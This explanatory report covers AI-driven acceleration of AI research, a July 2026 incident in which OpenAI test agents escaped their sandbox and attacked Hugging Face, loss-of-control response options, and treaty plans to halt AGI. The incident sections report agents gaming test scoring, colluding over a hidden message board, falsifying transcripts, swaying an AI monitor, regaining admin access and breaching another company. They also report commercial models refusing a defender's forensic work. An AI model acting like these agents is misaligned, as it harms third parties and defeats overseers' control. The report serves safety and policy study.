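By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and doesn't measure their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

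Anthropic also gave each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models' improvement is huge, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mean it can now train its models 52 times as fast.

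Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed its models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. This improvement is informative, but the comparison with people isn't fair, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

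OpenAI's researchers have handed a growing share of their work to AI agents. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours worked by OpenAI's research staff. In June the agents were still doing less work than the staff. Between January and August, researchers gave the agents longer and more complex tasks, but the agents rarely did high-level planning.

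Agents did much worse at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. They managed the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied these questions rejected both of the resulting papers. The newsletter argues that most benchmarks overstate what agents can do because they consist of tasks where success is easy to verify.

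Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. It says that great new ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. This is a reasonable argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for full recursive self-improvement, because a company whose researchers still choose every direction can progress only as fast as they can choose.

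### Why faster coding is not the same as faster progress

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole only so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. If coding takes up 60% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

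Hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress at OpenAI too, as they take up more of the researchers' time, according to Help Net Security. Google's leaders sound more confident. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. But Pichai was speaking on an earnings call, and statements like these are weaker evidence than measurements.

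Researchers need to measure the models rather than the staff to find out whether progress itself has sped up. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training and compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and access to staff for interviews. Since October 2025, the models' scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

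METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar problems with a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

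Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be roughly right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 45% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work overall would go about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. If AI later took over the remaining 55%, the overall speed-up could grow very quickly.

METR's index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which is where AI does best. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development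 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

Even with these problems, this is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research as a whole, not only the coding. However, a twofold speed-up doesn't show that r is greater than 1. A company that gives its researchers a very good tool gets faster once and may then stay at the new speed. Evidence of an explosion would be a speed-up that keeps growing because of the improvements it produces. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this finding.

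### Which takeoff lengths are still plausible?

METR's report surprised many forecasters. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had changed their forecasts only slightly. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

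The forecasters reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gave mid-2028, although such reports tend to be too high. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the old simulations that matched METR's estimate. This date is hard to trust because simulations that gave the observed speed-up such a small chance were probably wrong about something important, and the forecasters have not settled on what. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

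These forecasts are mostly about when the takeoff starts, but they also suggest that it could be short. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, and AI that can do all office work has about an even chance of arriving by the end of that year, the two may arrive only months apart. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoffs in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible.

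A takeoff from human-level AI research to superintelligence within days still looks very unlikely. Even with r = 2, ten software doublings would fit into a week only if the first took about two days. Companies need months to train their largest models, and AI researchers would have to cut that time enormously before AI could improve that fast. A takeoff of several months to a year is plausible, and the evidence from 2026 makes it more plausible than it was when Lifland gave it a 30% probability. One to three years is at least as easy to defend, because experiments need chips and AI did badly in the tests of open-ended research. A longer takeoff, in which progress stalls until companies have built many more chips, also remains possible.

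The early part of a takeoff may be hard to see from outside the company. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's latest published figure of 1.7 times because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published that finding on November 5, almost four months later. In a six-month takeoff, a similar delay would take up most of the time available to respond.

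## What could people do after a dangerous system appears?

People who face a dangerous AI system have to notice it, find out where it comes from, decide what to do, contain it and repair the damage. Two companies went through all of this in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped from their sandbox attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The harm was limited, but the incident shows how long people took to respond to a real attack by AI agents.

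Emergency planners call such an event a loss of control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, defines the term as AI operating outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and put each agent in a separate sandbox with no direct internet access. It turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks in this test, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

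*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a shared message board that other agents had improvised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring software. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release.

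The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving each other messages in an internal software service |
| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity at around the same time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue |
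| July 4–7 | The agents' activity takes the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI stops the test and discovers its link to the attack |
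| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, finding the last one on July 29 |

People disagree about whether the AI "went rogue". The social scientist Hannes Cools argued that this description shifts some blame away from OpenAI, because people had switched off the safeguards and instructed the models to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called it the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a hacking operation, according to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Cools is right that OpenAI created the conditions, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and tools from its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack outside the test fell more than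 a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often released models would do this, but much better evidence about how quickly a company notices and stops models that do.

### Noticing

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came eleven days after agents reached the internet and eight days after they first got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have acted much earlier. It shut the test down on July 20, 23 days after the June 27 alert. In between, it only paused its hacking tests briefly, because of the outage in early July.

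Hugging Face noticed sooner, even though the break-in began on a Saturday. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from harmless signals in its security data, and this exposed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first got into the company's systems early on July 11. Their last action came about two and a half days later, on the afternoon of Monday, July 13 (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026), after the security team had cut network access.

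One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI expected its agents to attack things. A stranger collecting passwords was obviously an intruder to Hugging Face, but hacking was normal to the OpenAI staff who traced the June alert to a hacking test.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI reads its models' written reasoning and looks for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, over nine days earlier than the real alert. But OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. The agents also wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scoring software, and a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

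An AI that checks another AI can also be fooled. The investigators used AI to analyze the agents' transcripts, and Wijk called that AI "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

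Governments have even less information to act on. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Most detection depends on tests that developers run themselves, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Anyone can also run and modify an open model without being monitored.

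### Finding the source

Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were or which model powered them. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, someone had alerted the FBI, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai).

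It took a week after the attack ended to identify the source, even though both companies are American and were willing to talk. A victim can usually defend itself without knowing the source, but it can't stop the attacker from trying again elsewhere. During that week OpenAI's models kept running. On July 19, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

If an attack threatened a whole country, a mistake about its source could be far more dangerous. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same crisis exercise four times at RAND. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems. They wanted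 very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Striking back at China, for example, would do nothing to stop a rogue AI and might end the cooperation needed to contain it.

The exercise gave its players the answer after a week, about as long as OpenAI and Hugging Face actually took to find it. But an AI trying to stay hidden could plant evidence against someone else, and the developer might not alert the government. The players therefore wanted a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model. They noted that most people with the right skills work for AI companies, and that the government would also need data from whoever owned the affected networks.

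### Deciding

OpenAI's slowest decision came on June 27, when its on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 other staff found that agents had taken over the internal service, and they shut the service down the same day. But the company's incident response leaders did not realize that hundreds of agents might be working together, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days later. After the July 19 alert, stopping the test took about a day.

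Nothing technical prevented OpenAI from stopping in June, but the staff did not think that what they saw was serious enough. Other companies could easily make the same mistake because, as Somani and colleagues found, there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The term "loss of control" now appears in a California law, a proposed federal law and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). But an engineer who gets an alert at night needs to know exactly what justifies stopping an expensive experiment.

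Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

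A government would find the decision much harder, because it might have to shut down data centers that hospitals, banks and the military depend on, possibly based on evidence that only one company has seen. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Members of Congress from both parties have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a way to shut down dangerous models.

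### Containing

OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed. The company brought the rebuilt service online early on July 6, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. It had repaired the flaws it knew about but kept running models that had already learned to look for such flaws. On July 19, a different model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get administrator access again. To contain an AI system, engineers may therefore have to remove both the system and everything it left behind that other systems could use.

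The second attempt went better. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to communicate. It stopped the test the same day. Within three days it reported that it had shut down the research model and related models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found one more version. OpenAI could search for these models because they were all on its own computers. Copies on other people's computers would have been much harder to find.

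Hugging Face was also lucky. The attack had already weakened before Hugging Face cut the agents off, partly because many of them had reached the end of their test runs by the morning of July 12, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. A system that kept itself running would not stop when a test ended.

Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough for that kind of system. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if an AI gained control over significant resources before anyone noticed.

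### What if it has spread around the world?

Vermeer examined three responses to an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world's computers, can survive without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. The United States might be able to carry out these responses alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, that would fall to about 50 volts, and many data centers may have comparable protection. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United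 States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thought that meeting all the conditions for success might be extremely unlikely.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but no one can shut it down from a single place. To stop traffic through the largest network operators, the US government would have to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. It has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of those addresses would keep most names working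 for about a day, and a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Cutting every physical connection is impossible in practice, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the power supply. It would also leave the AI running on every computer it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without the internet.

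The remaining option is to release specialized AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. To defeat an adaptable opponent, a hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. If its makers restricted it for safety, it might fail. Its best advantage would be computing power, because people could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

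The study gives no probabilities, but Vermeer concluded that the lack of good options makes prevention very important. That conclusion is reasonable if the rogue AI has already spread everywhere. But the study deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and responses that governments had agreed on in advance. Vermeer thinks such planning would create better options. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and replace broken chips would also be easier to stop than the one in the study.

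### Recovering

After containment, people have to find out what the system did and undo as much of it as they can. Hugging Face had to go through a record of more than 17,000 events. Using AI, it finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers. By July 16, three days after the attack ended, it had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

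OpenAI had to rebuild much more, including an entire computing cluster. It published its full account on August 26, five weeks after it first told the public. The independent investigators looked mostly at one week in July, and their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, where the behavior began. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though they wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. Other developers therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI's own explanation of how its models came to behave like this.

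All of this worked because the damage could be undone, as when a company replaces a stolen password. No recovery plan can undo deaths from an engineered pandemic.

### What can people prepare in advance?

Some preparations take only weeks. Thirty-seven days after it stopped the test, OpenAI published its new rules on who may pause an experiment, though it had not finished all the tools to enforce them. The RAND exercise for practicing decisions takes two hours and requires no preparation from participants. But a law that allows officials to shut down data centers could easily take a year or more, and operators would then have to practice shutting them down without cutting off hospitals. This authority would help against a far more capable system only while the system still depended on those data centers. If it had already copied itself elsewhere, or had convinced people that nothing was wrong,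 a shutdown would come too late or never happen.

Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for the model to copy itself to other computers and for criminals to steal it. OpenAI needed only days to lock up most of the weights once it knew which ones were dangerous, but it also has to redesign much of its research network to contain future models, which will probably take months. The July agents found several previously unknown flaws in a single piece of widely used software, so a developer can't rely on one barrier. Several independent barriers would hold longer. A computer with no network connection would be safer still, but developers want their models to do useful work, which usually requires a connection. A superintelligence might also persuade a person to let it out.

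Better cyber defenses for power, water and communications would help against any attacker, but they take years to build because thousands of organizations have to replace old equipment. The RAND participants especially wanted backup systems and communications that would survive a large attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making resilience a central aim without trying to change the pace of AI progress. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from a dictator or criminal with an obedient superintelligence, and from models that anyone can download. But nobody knows whether it would work, because the defenders would have to find almost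 every important weakness in constantly changing systems before the attacker did.

Biological defenses vary more. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a known pathogen, and governments could require this fairly soon. But a capable AI might design a pathogen that isn't on any list. Scientists can't develop a vaccine until they know the pathogen, and regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Masks and air filters work even against airborne germs that no scientist has seen before, so they are among the few defenses that could work reasonably well against a smarter designer. Governments would have to stockpile the masks and install the filters beforehand, and installing filters in most buildings would take years.

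An incident hotline could be ready within months. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had exchanged technical details through one on July 16, they might have found the connection several days earlier, since OpenAI's systems turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. RAND has discussed a scheme called "See Something, Say Something for Artificial Intelligence". After the incident, US Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that reporting was still voluntary and called for a legal duty to report containment failures. Somani and colleagues also recommend protecting employees who report their own company. These measures help only if people notice that a system is dangerous before it can do irreversible harm. If a superintelligence concealed its aims until then, nobody would have a reason to call earlier, and by then it might control the phone network.

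Defenders can set up defensive AI quickly if it already exists. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, so that other companies' safety filters don't get in the way. Ordinary language models were good enough against the July agents. Against a superintelligence, defenders would probably need an AI of similar ability, and they would have to trust it. The incident gives reason to doubt that they could. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that it was unethical, but they tended to help their "peers". If a company used one copy of a model to guard another, the guard could therefore join an attack instead of stopping it. A model with different training, or a weaker model whose behavior people understand better, would be safer, but a weaker guard might miss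 more.

### Does preparation work only against weak systems?

The July incident gives skeptics a good argument that preparation handles accidents humanity would survive anyway but fails in the case that matters most. The agents wrote down their plans, stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, and were mostly trying to get a better test score. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A far more capable system could hide its plans until nobody could stop it, as Bostrom feared. Many participants in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread widely.

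One counterargument is that people learn to handle bigger accidents from small ones. METR wants AI companies to log cases where agents clearly violate people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of such cases across all the major companies. Smith and colleagues think US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises rather than rules made in advance. OpenAI and Hugging Face improved their alarms after July and would probably catch the same agents much sooner today.

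But companies do not always learn from an early incident. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. After the outage, it fixed the software and resumed testing. It changed how it responds to such behavior only after its models had attacked another company. If a company treats each incident as a technical fault, it may keep repairing individual flaws while its models get better at finding new ones. Public reports and outside investigations make this less likely, because other companies can also learn from them and ask whether the repairs were enough.

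The speed of future models matters just as much. In July the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in just under 13 hours. OpenAI's new rules allow about an hour from a worrying sign to a pause, so people could have stopped these agents long before they got that far. A model 13 times as fast would finish the same attack in about an hour, by the time people paused it. An automatic shutdown could be faster than a person, but it still depends on an alarm that the model can't avoid. Preparation is therefore most promising if takeoff is slow enough for people to learn from several incidents before a model can hide from their alarms. If such a model comes first, they may not get a chance to improve their preparations.

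## What would have to be restricted to stop AGI from being built?

Governments could try to stop anyone from building a model that might learn to hide before people can detect it. They would have to restrict chips, large training runs, better algorithms and existing AI models, which developers increasingly need to do part of the research. A halt would have to cover all four, because developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

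Two groups have worked out in detail how governments could restrict AI development. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., November 2025), would stop the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended in *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let AI advance slowly to the level of top human experts and hold it there for several years.

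### Chips and chip factories

Chips are the easiest of the four to control, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues add that probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them.

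*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, states that the chip designers and factories are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. Washington and Beijing could therefore jointly order the factories to sell only to licensed customers. Neither could do this alone, because SMIC does not take orders from Washington and TSMC does not take orders from Beijing.

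That still leaves the chips that companies already own, which they could hide, resell through intermediaries or scatter over many small sites. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a ban on production would shrink the stock, but too slowly to stop a project close to success. Governments could also destroy the chips and dismantle the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against this option because people would lose all the benefits of AI chips.

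### Training runs

The chips in a large training run need very fast connections between them, so they are housed together in large data centers. A government that controls those data centers can also control large training runs. A law could require the few companies that can afford the biggest runs to get permission before starting any run above a certain size.

Developers could get around a legal limit on training compute in several ways. They could split a training run across many small sites, although slow connections between the sites make this less efficient. They could also take a finished model and train it further (post-training), which usually needs much less compute than training a new one. The limit also wouldn't prevent improvements that need no training. For example, a better way of prompting an old model can make it much better at some tasks.

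### Research

How many people a government would have to restrict depends on the level of expertise it targets. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments could quickly affect most of the 5,000 by acting through employers, funders and journals, but would have much less influence over a few people working privately on ordinary computers, or over researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement.

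### Existing models that do AI research

The MIRI draft focuses on limiting training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That is no longer true. METR attributes most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up to AI, so a halt that began now would also have to limit how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that such limits would need more invasive controls than limits on training.

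A few companies control the computers that run the best models, and they could refuse to let anyone, including their own staff, use those models for AI research. Many companies already scan requests for signs of attempts to make a biological weapon. AI research is harder to recognize because much of it is ordinary programming. A simpler rule would limit the share of compute that a company may use for research. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the example of 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. An auditor would not have to judge every request to enforce this limit, but a company could disguise its own research as work for a customer.

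Once a model has been released for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw all the copies. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had openly released many of them. The MIRI draft would allow people to keep using these models and restrict only further training.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the draft limits the size of training runs. If someone exceeded the limits without permission, the other countries would assume the aim was to build superintelligence.

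| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission needed, and only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Forbidden |

For a run that needs permission, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run. The draft's upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit.

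**Chips.** Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At low numerical precision, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training uses half of that, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore easily do the training that needs no permission, but a forbidden run would be very slow.

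Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into registered facilities. Big data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track every chip, and the United States and China could also limit how many the world makes each year.

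The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, and on designing or making better AI chips. Where it bans such research outright, it also bans funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

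Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that do not join. Sales of other advanced chips, which the draft defines as any made with 28-nanometer technology or better, would need special authorization. Many everyday products contain such chips, so refusing to join could be very expensive. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, though the authors suggest that members could stop this too. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

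**Enforcement.** Members would normally start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the offending country had joined. The member that acted would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

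These rules would work better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. At first, only those two would sit on the council that runs the agreement, and the council could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own data centers. The other would then have to choose between imposing sanctions and attacking a nuclear power.

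### How Plan A works

Plan A begins with a similar halt. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They declare their computing infrastructure and stop all training of new models, while people keep using existing ones. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centers that the other may audit. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

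Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at what the plan calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which can do what the best human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centers. Development continues to superintelligence in 2040, when people are confident that they have solved alignment, but the pause can go on indefinitely if they have not.

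Plan A would therefore not prevent AGI but delay it until the 2030s, and delay superintelligence until at least 2040. It gives three main reasons for preferring this to a complete stop, which it calls Plan S. Arms treaties tend to collapse, some within a few years. A country could also hide some chips, and Plan A calculates that a secret project using 1.5% of them might achieve an intelligence explosion in something over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a computer of the size universities have train a dangerous model. Plan A aims for the world to solve alignment before any of this happens, with help from AI that a complete stop would forbid.

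Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but they would keep the weights secret. In the scenario's default forecast, AI takes two months to get from top-expert level to superintelligence, so a hidden project that obtained a top-expert-level model could reach superintelligence very quickly.

The plan also tries to make progress reversible, because the world would keep building computing power during the deal. If the deal failed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute, according to 80,000 Hours. The scenario therefore puts new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centers rather than lose them to the other. This works only if both governments would be willing to destroy some of their most valuable property during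 a crisis.

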